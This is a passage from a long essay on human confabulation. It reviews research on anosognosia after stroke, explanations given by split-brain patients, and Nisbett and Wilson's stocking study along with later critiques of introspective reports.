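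Researchers disagree about which part fails. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients no longer form the intention to move, so their brains predict nothing and a motionless arm causes no mismatch. Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed that the intention and the prediction survive but the contrary feedback never arrives. Anna Berti and her colleagues also think the intention survives, but they place the damage in the comparator. Heilman's theory could explain why a patient fails to notice her paralysis, but it has more difficulty explaining why CR seemed to think that she had carried out the movement.

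The first attempts to detect intentions to move each studied a single patient, and they gave opposite results. When people squeeze with one hand, the chest muscles on both sides normally tense. In 1994 Heilman's group found that one man with anosognosia tensed neither side when he tried to squeeze with his weak hand, which suggested that he had formed no intention to squeeze. Berti's group objected that he could squeeze a little and so was not completely paralysed. In another patient, they found that a muscle at the back of the neck tensed when she tried to reach with her paralysed arm.

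Jenkinson and two colleagues later studied planning in eight patients with anosognosia, ten paralysed patients without it and 22 healthy people. They showed each person a picture of a handle, half pink and half yellow, and asked which half the thumb would touch if they grasped it. Each person then grasped a real handle. Patients could not do this with the paralysed hand, so the researchers used the mirror image of the good hand's grip to infer how the paralysed hand would have grasped it. In both groups of patients, about 80% of the predicted grips matched the real ones. Patients with anosognosia could plan movements of the paralysed arm as well as the other patients could, so poor planning alone cannot explain why they don't know about the paralysis.

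### The false-hand experiment

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether the intention to move makes patients report movements that never happened. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without. Each patient saw a realistic rubber hand and believed it was their own left hand. The experimenters could make it move or keep it still.

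They also varied what the patient expected. In some trials they told the patient to move the left hand, in others they said an experimenter would move it, and in others they gave no reason to expect movement. Afterwards they asked, "Did your left hand move?"

When the rubber hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to say it had moved if they had been trying to move it themselves. If they had expected someone else to move it, they could correctly report that it had not moved. Patients without anosognosia did not claim that a still hand had moved, whatever they had intended.

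This is good evidence that patients don't simply fail to look at their left side, since the same patients noticed a motionless hand in the same place when they weren't trying to move it. It supports the view that the intention to move overrides what they see. A patient who says "yes, I moved it" may have tried to move her hand and mistaken the attempt for the movement.

Eight people is a very small sample. Fotopoulou and colleagues report the highest statistic that two groups of four can produce, so the effect was larger in every patient with anosognosia than in any patient without it. That result would still occur by chance about once in 70 tries. The experiment also tests only what patients believe within seconds of an attempt to move. It does not explain how someone can fall out of bed because she tried to walk and still believe the next day that she can walk.

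### Signs of partial knowledge

Some patients deny that they are paralysed but stay in bed. This is weak evidence that they know they are paralysed, because someone who has just had a stroke has other reasons to stay there. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou also cite an experiment in which patients with anosognosia responded more slowly to words related to paralysis, which suggests that the words meant something to them.

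Patients' answers can also depend on how a doctor words the question. The psychologist Anthony Marcel and his colleagues found that patients could respond differently when asked "Are either of your arms weak?" and when asked about the arm, "Is it ever naughty? Does it ever not do what you want?" They also asked patients how well they could walk at present, and then how well the examiner could walk in the patient's state. Some patients overestimated themselves but recognised that the examiner would have difficulty. Both questions depend on the same fact about the patient's body, so a failure to compare predictions with feedback cannot by itself explain the difference. At least some of these patients had information about their paralysis that they did not use when they spoke about themselves.

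### Recovery after cold water and after a video

Doctors sometimes put cold water in a patient's ear to test the balance system. Small studies published in 1987 and 1992 found that this could make anosognosia disappear for a short time. Vocat and colleagues point out that a purely psychological defence would not easily explain such a recovery. Berti's group suggests that the cold water briefly activates the surviving parts of the comparator, but nobody has shown that it does.

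A video had a more lasting effect on one woman with severe anosognosia, whom Fotopoulou and three colleagues described in 2009. They filmed her while they asked about her condition and held out a hand for her to reach with her left. She reached with her right hand and said nothing. When they pressed her, she agreed that she had used her right hand, but when they asked whether she could do it with her left, she did nothing. After she watched the recording, her awareness of the paralysis returned suddenly and permanently. Her mood became much worse, but the researchers saw no other change in her thinking or emotions. She later said she had kept hoping she could move.

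The video let her see herself as other people saw her. It also let her see her failure to move when she was no longer trying, so she was not predicting a movement that could conflict with what she saw. Because she recovered completely from anosognosia after watching it, the researchers could not test which of these differences helped her.

Two later patients also regained awareness after watching themselves, one 15 days and the other 89 days after a stroke, according to *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*. The first might soon have recovered anyway, but this is less likely for the second. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) found mixed results for treatments. Watching oneself and practising tasks that expose errors looked more promising than most, while some other treatments worked only briefly.

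### Three disconnected systems

In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), Pacella, Foulon and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 174 patients whose left arm was severely weak or paralysed after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Anosognosia was present in 95 of them and absent in 79. The researchers mapped the damage in each patient's brain scan, then used scans of ten healthy people to estimate which connections the damage had probably cut. Their analysis allowed for differences in age, the size of the damage, memory span and neglect.

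Damage or disconnection in three systems predicted anosognosia:

- The premotor loop helps to prepare and monitor movements.
- Parts of the limbic system contribute to memory, emotion and thinking about oneself.
- The ventral attention network draws attention to events that matter.

No single system could account for the condition. The best-fitting statistical model combined the disconnections with direct damage to three brain areas. Pacella and colleagues conclude that the condition arises only when a patient has trouble monitoring movement, recognising that a failure matters and revising her beliefs about herself.

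The sample makes this stronger evidence than the single cases, but the scans show only where the damage was. The researchers relied on earlier work for the function of each brain system and did not test whether these patients had lost that function. They also used data from healthy brains to estimate which connections were cut, as the studies of blindness did.

### Why the belief survives the evidence

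Coltheart, Langdon and McKay (2011), in *Delusional Belief*, argue that many delusions need two faults, one that suggests a false idea and another that stops the person from rejecting it. This theory could help separate the faulty monitoring from the failure to revise a belief.

Their main example is the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Most people sweat very slightly more when they see a familiar face. In one study, five patients with the delusion lacked this extra response, though they could recognise the faces. A man who sees his wife and feels no familiar response might well have the thought that she is someone else. But people with damage to a certain part of the frontal lobes also lack the response, and they don't believe in impostors. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that patients with the delusion must also have a fault in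 how they evaluate beliefs.

Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart (2005), in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, extended the theory to paralysed patients. The patient's belief that she can move her left arm is an ordinary one, and it was true until her stroke. The first fault therefore only has to hide the evidence that the belief is now false, for example because she has lost feeling in the arm, rather than suggest the idea. The second fault stops her from working out the truth when she sees the arm lie still or when her doctors tell her it is paralysed.

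The false-hand experiment suggests that the first fault can create false evidence of movement as well as hide evidence of paralysis. If a patient experiences her intention to move as a movement, each attempt seems to give her new support for her old belief that she can move.

The second fault is harder to establish. Saying a patient has "impaired belief evaluation" comes close to restating that she won't change her mind, unless someone can measure the impairment separately. Coltheart and colleagues predict damage to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Pacella and colleagues identified areas of direct damage elsewhere, although one of the cut connections leads to the lower part of the frontal lobe.

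A general fault in evaluating beliefs should also produce many false beliefs, yet some patients deny that an arm is paralysed while admitting that a leg is. Coltheart and colleagues reply that the system for evaluating beliefs is weakened, not destroyed, so it can reject an odd idea that comes and goes but not one that a lasting fault keeps supporting. The cold-water results fit this reply, since a destroyed system could not recover, even for a few minutes or hours, but they fit Berti's explanation equally well.

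Patients learn little from failing. Vocat and colleagues asked patients to rate how well they could do everyday tasks that involved the weak arm, such as combing their hair or opening a bottle. Three days after the stroke, 69% overestimated themselves before trying, 54% just after trying, and 47% fifteen minutes later. A week after the stroke, the figures were 52%, 53% and 55%, so trying and failing no longer made any clear difference. None of them overestimated what they could do with the good hand alone.

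A failed movement may not correct a patient's belief that she can move. She may not experience it as a failure, see that it matters, or connect it with what she believes about her body. If she does all of these, she may still excuse the failure. The patient who said "I'm not Superman!" explained why his arm did not go up while still believing he could move it. Healthy people who wrongly explain a choice seldom face such a test, because nobody shows them the real cause. Their explanations can survive even if nothing is wrong with how they correct their beliefs.

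## Split-brain patients who explain actions they did not knowingly start

With split-brain patients, researchers can choose the cause of an action and hide it from the half of the brain that controls speech. They can then ask the patient why he acted.

### The operation and the two halves of the visual field

When medication fails to control severe epilepsy, surgeons can cut the corpus callosum, which joins the brain's two hemispheres. This operation, called a callosotomy, creates a split brain but leaves deeper connections between the hemispheres in place. Patients usually seem ordinary afterwards and say they feel unchanged.

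This puzzled the brain researcher Roger Sperry, who set out to learn what the corpus callosum does, first in cats and monkeys (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020, *A little history goes a long way*). In the early 1960s his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients.

Gazzaniga's tests relied on how the eyes connect to the brain. Light from the left side of a scene lands on the right half of each retina, which sends signals to the right hemisphere. Signals about the right side of the scene go to the left hemisphere. If a patient looks straight at a dot and a picture appears to the left of it for a quarter of a second, only his right hemisphere receives the picture, because it disappears before he can turn his eyes to it. In a healthy brain, the corpus callosum would pass the information to the left hemisphere.

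In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. A split-brain patient can therefore name a spoon that appears on the right. When it appears on the left, he typically says he saw nothing, but can pick out a spoon with his left hand.

### The chicken and the shovel

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient known as P.S. They showed him a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, so that his left hemisphere saw the claw and his right hemisphere saw the snow. They asked him to choose related pictures from a set. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a snow shovel with his left.

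When they asked him why, he said it was simple. The claw went with the chicken and, in the version Hirstein quotes, "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

The experimenters had good reason to think he was wrong about why he chose the shovel. They had shown the snow scene to the hemisphere controlling his left hand, and the shovel was the picture that matched that scene. His left hemisphere, which produced the explanation, had access to the claw and the sight of both hands pointing, but not to the snow scene. An outsider who had seen only the claw and the two choices might well have given the same explanation.

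P.S. may have thought the experimenters were asking how the pictures could be connected. If so, he was offering a justification rather than naming a cause, like Swati with her stockings. Another test is harder to read that way. P.S. could speak only with his left hemisphere but could read with both, so the experimenters could give his right hemisphere written commands by showing them on the left. When the command was "stand up", he stood, and when they asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." His answer named a motive, but the experimenters knew he had stood up because of the command.

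### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that explains a person's behaviour in words using whatever information reaches it, even when that information doesn't include the real cause. The researchers explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it stressful when events don't match their expectations. On this account, P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not started, and finding a reason relieved the stress. Gazzaniga thought healthy people also make up causes for their behaviour, and that this helps them feel they have a single mind even though many separate processes guide what they do.

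P.S.'s answers fit this account but don't establish all of it. He gave his reasons when someone asked for them, so the tests don't show that he felt any need for a reason beforehand. The tests also can't show that only the left hemisphere invents explanations, because a patient who can speak only with his left hemisphere will use it for every spoken explanation, true or false.

Hirstein adds that an interpreter would explain how a patient comes up with a reason, but not why he fails to notice that the reason is bad. Patients can also miss their errors when they aren't explaining anything. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a split-brain patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching a picture on the left with one on the right but felt very confident about his performance.

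### How often patients invent an answer

The best-known invented reasons come from one patient, P.S. LeDoux and colleagues write that he routinely told a story that made sense of his responses, but they don't report how many answers he gave or how often, if ever, he admitted that he did not know. Another patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. According to de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it, but that does not mean he invented a reason.

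Hirstein and his colleagues measured how often two patients, A.A. and L.B., confabulated by giving a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". Each patient looked at the nose of an assistant sitting opposite while an experimenter held up an object and asked him to name it. The object was either to the patient's left, where only his right hemisphere could receive it, or behind his head. On the study's confabulation index, the patients were roughly twice as likely to confabulate when the object was on the left as when it was behind them, and they were more confident in their answers. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?" after a confabulated answer, the patients immediately said "yep" or "positive".

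Since the index cannot exceed 1, it must have been about a half or less when the object was behind the patient's head. In those trials, the patients said "I don't know" at least about as often as they gave a wrong name, so they were able to admit ignorance.

Hirstein suspects that the right hemisphere can signal that it has an answer without passing on the answer itself. Feelings seem to cross in this way. One patient could not name Hitler when his picture appeared on the left, but said that the person had done something negative. A simpler possibility is that patients expect to be able to name an object in plain view, since they can usually tell that something has appeared on the left even when they can't say what it is. If they know that the object is behind their head, they have an obvious reason to say they don't know. Under either explanation, the experiment concerned the names of objects,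 so it doesn't show how often patients invent reasons for their actions.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent patient, TJ, who tried to copy patterns with coloured cubes. With her right hand, she could not even arrange four cubes in a square, and she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then copied five out of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Her right hand probably failed because the right hemisphere, which is usually better at such tasks, could no longer help it. But TJ was making an excuse for a failure, as Bychowski's blind soldier did, whereas P.S. was explaining a successful action that his other hemisphere had started. Bekir and colleagues call the observation anecdotal, and TJ tried only two patterns with her right hand.

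### One consciousness or two

The answers of one split-brain patient, P.S., gave researchers some reason to think that such a patient might have two minds. When they showed him a question on his left asking what job he wanted, he used his left hand to spell "race car driver" in Scrabble letters, but when they asked him aloud, he said "draftsman".

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, challenged the idea that split-brain patients have two minds. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Like earlier patients, these two could not compare something on the left with something on the right. But they could report, aloud or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. The researchers concluded that the patients' perception was divided but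 their consciousness was not. Both patients had had the operation decades earlier, and according to Discover magazine, the researchers accepted that patients might develop ways to reconnect the two sides over time.

In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied that some information could cross between two separate streams of consciousness. Deeper connections might carry rough information about location. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, so a patient might point correctly with either hand without any information crossing. Patients may also use cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere triggers a tiny movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that gives the other a clue.

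L.B. seems to have used a strategy of this kind. He could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer to name larger ones. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". His response times support this account, just as response times supported the reports of people who said they had run through the alphabet. A split-brain patient can evidently describe some of his mental steps correctly.

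Pinto's group objected that their patients responded about equally fast with either hand, which would be surprising if one hemisphere first had to pass a clue to the other. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had many years to practise, and that each hemisphere's control of the arm on its own side could also explain the equal speeds. They added that Pinto's group had not reported response times for spoken answers, where a delay would have suggested cross-cueing or some other transfer.

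Volz and colleagues cite a visual search experiment as evidence for two streams of consciousness. Split-brain patients found a target among other shapes about twice as fast when the shapes were spread across both halves of the visual field as when they were all in one half. Healthy people gained no such benefit. This is strong evidence that split-brain patients can run two searches at once. But de Haan and colleagues point out that many unconscious processes run in parallel in healthy brains too, so two searches need not mean two conscious minds.

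De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto and Volz from opposite sides of the dispute, agree that the existing evidence cannot settle whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options by imagining something different for each, then using brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, it would be hard to argue that the patient had a single mind.

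### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested three patients with a complete callosotomy and a fourth, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. All four did well when a task involved only one hemisphere. The table shows how many answers they got right when information had to pass from one hemisphere to the other.

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
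|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | no result |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers had expected BT to share only visual information between his hemispheres, because the fibres he kept normally connect visual areas, but he did well on every task. Brain scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also showed that activity in his two hemispheres was coordinated much as in healthy people. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant had trouble with particular tasks. They may have kept fewer fibres, or researchers may have tested them before their brains had time to adapt. BT's first tests took place almost six years after his operation.

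Bekir and colleagues see their results as evidence against Pinto's view, since the three patients with a complete cut showed no unified control over their responses. The finger-counting results don't contradict Pinto's findings, because his patients reported that something was there and where it was, not what it was. The touch results are harder to reconcile with a general unity of control, since TJ only had to show a location but was right in just 4 of 30 trials.

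With so few trials, however, a patient may fail to beat chance even if some information crosses. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, but the researchers counted this as a failure. They put chance at 20%, and someone guessing at that rate would get at least three right about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off.

Deeper connections probably can't fully replace the corpus callosum. All four patients still had them, yet only BT did well throughout. A conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports simulations in which these connections could not support widespread communication between the hemispheres. The connections might still carry information as simple as the location of a flash.

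### What the dispute changes about P.S.

If P.S. had two streams of consciousness, one may have included the sight of the snow and the reason for choosing the shovel, while the explanation came from the other. His mistake would resemble one person's wrong guess about another's motives. If he had one consciousness with divided perception, he may have seen the snow but been unable to name it or use it in his answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest that earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant they couldn't identify what they saw.

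Either way, P.S.'s explanation left out the picture that led him to choose the shovel, so Gazzaniga can say that P.S. confabulated without settling how many minds he had. But Gazzaniga can't assume that the cause was unconscious. If P.S.'s right hemisphere had its own consciousness, the snow may have been a conscious reason that he could not express in speech. His case would then be a poor model for healthy people whose choices are influenced by something they never consciously consider.

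### From the patients to healthy people

A healthy person who saw the snow scene could say that she chose the shovel because of the snow. BT's results suggest that even a small part of the corpus callosum can be enough to share such information, although Bekir's tests did not include explaining a choice.

Gazzaniga's extension to healthy people therefore depends on a different gap, between speech and processes that never become conscious. Such processes exist, but split-brain studies cannot show how often they determine a healthy person's choices, or whether she would then invent a reason or say she didn't know. The case of P.S. makes it credible that someone can give a fluent reason without noticing that he doesn't know the real one. To find out whether healthy people do the same, researchers have to study influences they overlook, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table.

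## The stocking study: shoppers who did not name the position effect

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and invited passers-by to take part in what they presented as a consumer survey. Each of the 52 participants said which pair was the best quality and then explained the choice.

People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected it, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

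The researchers found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to manipulate how the garments smelled. In a similar study, 378 people judged four nightgowns that really were different, and they too favoured the one on the right. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why this happens, but they suggested that shoppers are used to looking around before they choose, so they favour whatever they see later.

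If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen each pair of stockings. Some of those who chose the rightmost pair would presumably have chosen it wherever it was placed, and nobody can tell which ones. The study therefore shows that the shoppers as a group didn't mention something that affected their choices, but it can't show this of any particular shopper.

### Other influences that people missed

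In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. The room was full of objects such as poles, clamps and extension cords, and people quickly found some easy solutions. After each one, Maier told them to do it a different way.

One much harder solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other cord. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. He then asked how they had thought of it. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the moving cord had helped.

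Maier also showed some people a decoy before the useful hint. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. Everyone who saw the decoy first said that the twirling weight had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part. This makes the correct answers from people who saw no decoy less impressive. They may have remembered how the cord helped them, or they may have picked the most plausible cause and been lucky that there was no decoy.

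Nisbett and Wilson looked for similar errors in word association. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as the reason for an answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it or they liked the box.

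When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. To find out whether this was awareness or guesswork, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each expected answer:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ students whom the pair influenced

They could not count the students influenced by a pair directly, so they estimated the number by comparing students who had learned the pair with students who had not. Suppose that 8 out of 40 students who learned "ocean–moon" say "Tide", and so do 4 out of 40 who never saw it. The pair seems to have influenced about four students. If two students report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 50%, and if six do, it is 150%. The real ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for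 others many more students reported one than the pair had probably influenced.

Even a ratio of 100% would not prove awareness, because the students who reported an influence might not be the ones who were influenced. Some of the students who gave other reasons may also have been right. If learning the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave those answers would have done so anyway, and "Tide is the best-known detergent" may well have been the right explanation for them.

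In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being cold and rigid. His appearance, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both interviews. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that these features had made them like him less.

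People also named influences that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. This changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read the passage said that it had made the extract more powerful. If it had noticeably increased the impact for all of them, the average would have been higher with the passage than without it. However, the question may have encouraged the error, because a student who is shown a passage and asked how it affected her could easily assume that it had some effect. Nisbett and Wilson accept that such expectations may have contributed, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* argues that these expectations undermine the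 data more generally.

Neither poor focus nor the noise of a power saw outside the room lowered students' ratings of a film. The students were right about the focus more often than about the noise. Only 27% of those who saw the film out of focus said that this had lowered their ratings, while 55% of those who heard the saw said that the noise had.

### What Nisbett and Wilson concluded

Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions from these experiments and from earlier research:

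1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement, a choice or the solution to a problem. Any introspective access they have is not enough to make their reports generally reliable.
2. When people report how a stimulus affected them, they may not consult a memory of the process at all. They may instead use general theories to judge whether such an effect is plausible.
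3. People's reports are sometimes correct, but correct reports come from the same general theories as wrong ones. They do not come from direct awareness of the process.

Research on bystanders illustrates the second conclusion. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone when more witnesses are present. They asked participants, in every way they could think of, whether the other witnesses had influenced them, and the participants always said no. When they described the experiments to outsiders, the outsiders also said that the presence of other people would make no difference. Both groups seem to have shared a theory of helping that leaves out the number of witnesses.

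The third conclusion is the boldest, and the stocking study can't support it because none of the shoppers correctly named the influence of position. The main support for it comes from Nisbett and Bellows, who found that readers and observers were about equally accurate about what affected ratings of a job applicant's intelligence. The researchers had predicted this, because everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence.

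Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that their own predictions were poor: most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did. This makes it less likely that they had picked only the cases that suited them. But odd influences, such as a word pair or a place in a row, are still not a fair sample of what affects people's judgements.

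They also concede that a student may have been right that something else influenced her more than the factor they were studying, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments do not show that people could never report such influences. Someone with training might do better if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a decision. In a fuller report of four experiments the following year, Wilson and Nisbett still concluded that asking people what influenced them may be of little use to researchers who want to know the true causes.

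If people are only applying theories, it is strange that their explanations feel like direct knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson think one reason is that the theories go uncorrected. Someone who blames his insomnia on stress can always find something stressful in his life. If he sleeps well during his most stressful week of the year, he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

### Whether people could have known the answer

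In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. If a wrong report shows that people lack access to their mental processes, and a correct one shows only that they have a good theory, it is hard to see what report could count against the position.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers allows for such evidence. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) cites three later studies in which speakers did better than observers. These studies are evidence against the claim that observers generally do just as well, but they don't show whether the speakers' advantage comes from awareness of the process or only from knowing private facts.

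Smith and Miller also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests, and they found evidence of access when they reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows. This is a serious problem for the third conclusion, which relies heavily on that study. It matters less for the stocking study, which had no accurate reports for a better test to detect.

They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them inaccessible to participants. In the job-applicant study, for example, each reader saw the file either with the spilled coffee or without it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) likewise argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that a person in this type of experiment cannot remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never compared herself with them.

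This objection explains why the readers got it wrong, but they could still have said that they didn't know. It doesn't address Nisbett and Wilson's complaint that people answer such questions readily.

Ericsson and Simon offer their own account of when reports can be trusted. While someone works on a task, she briefly holds what she is attending to in short-term memory and can say it aloud. If someone asks her later, she has to retrieve it from long-term memory, where it may be incomplete or hard to find. If she never attended to something, she has no memory of it to retrieve and can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon therefore expect people who think aloud during a task to give more reliable reports than people who explain themselves afterwards.

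There is strong evidence that thinking aloud is accurate when people are following a conscious rule. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated their rule on every trial, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But they had good reason to attend to the rule. A shopper has no such reason to attend to the stockings' position, so she might think aloud throughout without mentioning it.

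Ericsson and Simon also point to a less familiar result from Maier's experiment. People who said the solution had come to them in a single step did not report the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the moving cord may have prompted the idea so directly that some people had no memory of it to report. This fits the people who didn't mention a hint, but those who saw the decoy named the wrong hint, so they had probably inferred their answer, as Nisbett and Wilson would also say.

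The wording of a question can also invite guesswork. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling hands. They then tolerated four times as much electric current as people who could attribute these symptoms only to the shocks. When an interviewer asked, "Why do you suppose you did?", a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon reasonably doubt that anyone would take this question as a request to remember a thought process. But the interviewer then asked whether it had occurred to people that the pill was causing their symptoms, which is a question about memory. Only 3 of the 12 said it had.

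Ericsson and Simon's last complaint is that most of these researchers waited too long before asking. This hardly applies to the stocking study, because the interviewer asked for a reason as soon as the shopper announced a choice.

### A true reason that leaves out its cause

Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for a good test of awareness:

- Reliability: people's answers should not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look sensible.
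- Relevance: the question should be about the information that people used in deciding.
- Immediacy: people should answer during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards.
- Sensitivity: people should have the same cues in front of them when they answer as when they decided.

The stocking study meets the third requirement but is weaker on the first, since shoppers may have thought it silly to mention position. Newell and Shanks focus on the second requirement and argue that the interviewer asked about the wrong thing.

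Their argument, which they credit to Smith and Miller, starts with the order in which the shoppers looked at the stockings, one pair at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper also prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last. The pairs are identical, so she prefers the second to the first, the third to the second and the fourth to the third, and ends up with the rightmost pair. If she had started on the right, she would have ended up with the leftmost.

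On this account, the position of the stockings matters only because it determines the order in which she sees them. She decides by comparing their quality. Newell and Shanks conclude that she is right to give quality as her reason and to deny that position influenced her. They compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

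They are right that the shopper may have chosen on quality, but that doesn't make her denial correct. The interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect. If the same pair had been at the left end of the row, she would probably have passed it over, so position did have an effect, even if only through the order in which she compared the pairs. Likewise, if all four flats were identical and most people took the one they saw on Thursday, the order of the viewings would be part of the explanation, and anyone who denied this would be mistaken.

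A shopper who says "the knit is better" could therefore be reporting her reason correctly while leaving out what caused it. Perhaps the fourth pair seemed finer to her because she saw it last, and she chose it because it seemed finer. She would then be like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Her explanation would be partly faithful, since it includes a real step in her decision but omits what led to it.

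But she may have noticed no difference between the pairs. The rule requires only that each pair be no worse than the one before, so she could choose the last pair without ever believing it was better. If she thought of the knit only when the interviewer asked for a reason, her explanation is unfaithful, and she is like Roberto. Nisbett and Wilson recorded only what people chose and what they said afterwards, so their results can't show which of these two possibilities is true.

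A researcher could separate them by asking people to rate the knit of each pair before they knew they would have to choose. Having half the people start from the right would also show whether the effect depends on where the stockings are or on the order in which people see them. Newell and Shanks add that the choice would count as unconsciously driven only if shoppers denied comparing the pairs in sequence, and nobody asked them whether they had.

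Newell and Shanks also argue that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in any of the areas of decision-making they review. Other psychologists thought this went too far. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that researchers have not shown that an "intelligent" unconscious exists, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) say that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, and that the way the mind is organised makes gaps between thinking and reporting likely.

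*Telling Just What We Know* likewise separates the decision process from causes such as position. It adds that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. If a shopper works out afterwards why she must have chosen a pair, she is reasoning about herself, and a mistake in that reasoning is not a failure of introspection.

This may well show that introspection was not at fault, but it doesn't make the shopper's explanation correct. Someone who asks why she chose the rightmost pair usually wants to know what led her to choose it, and a wrong answer is just as unhelpful whether it came from bad reasoning or bad introspection.

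### Choosing between identical things

The philosopher Antony (2014), in *Degraded conditions*, accepts much of Newell and Shanks's argument but thinks it doesn't explain why, if the shoppers were following a rule for comparing pairs, none of them said so. She answers that the experiment practically invited them to confabulate. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for preferring one pair that they could find by introspection, and any they gave was bound to be wrong. Antony compares this to testing colour vision in dim light. People would do badly, but we would learn little about how well they see colours in daylight. Similarly, introspection might be reliable when people do choose for a reason.

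The nightgown study partly answers her. The nightgowns differed, so people could have had real reasons for choosing one, yet none mentioned position. But someone who picked the rightmost nightgown because she liked its colour may have correctly named her main reason and missed only a smaller influence.

The students who disliked the cold teacher are harder for Antony to explain. His behaviour gave them an obvious reason to dislike him, yet they said that his accent and appearance had contributed to their dislike, when in fact their dislike had affected how they judged his accent and appearance. She could reply that this was not a normal case either, since she also excludes judgements in which emotional reactions play a part. But a great many everyday judgements about people involve emotional reactions, and her defence covers fewer judgements as she excludes more of these.

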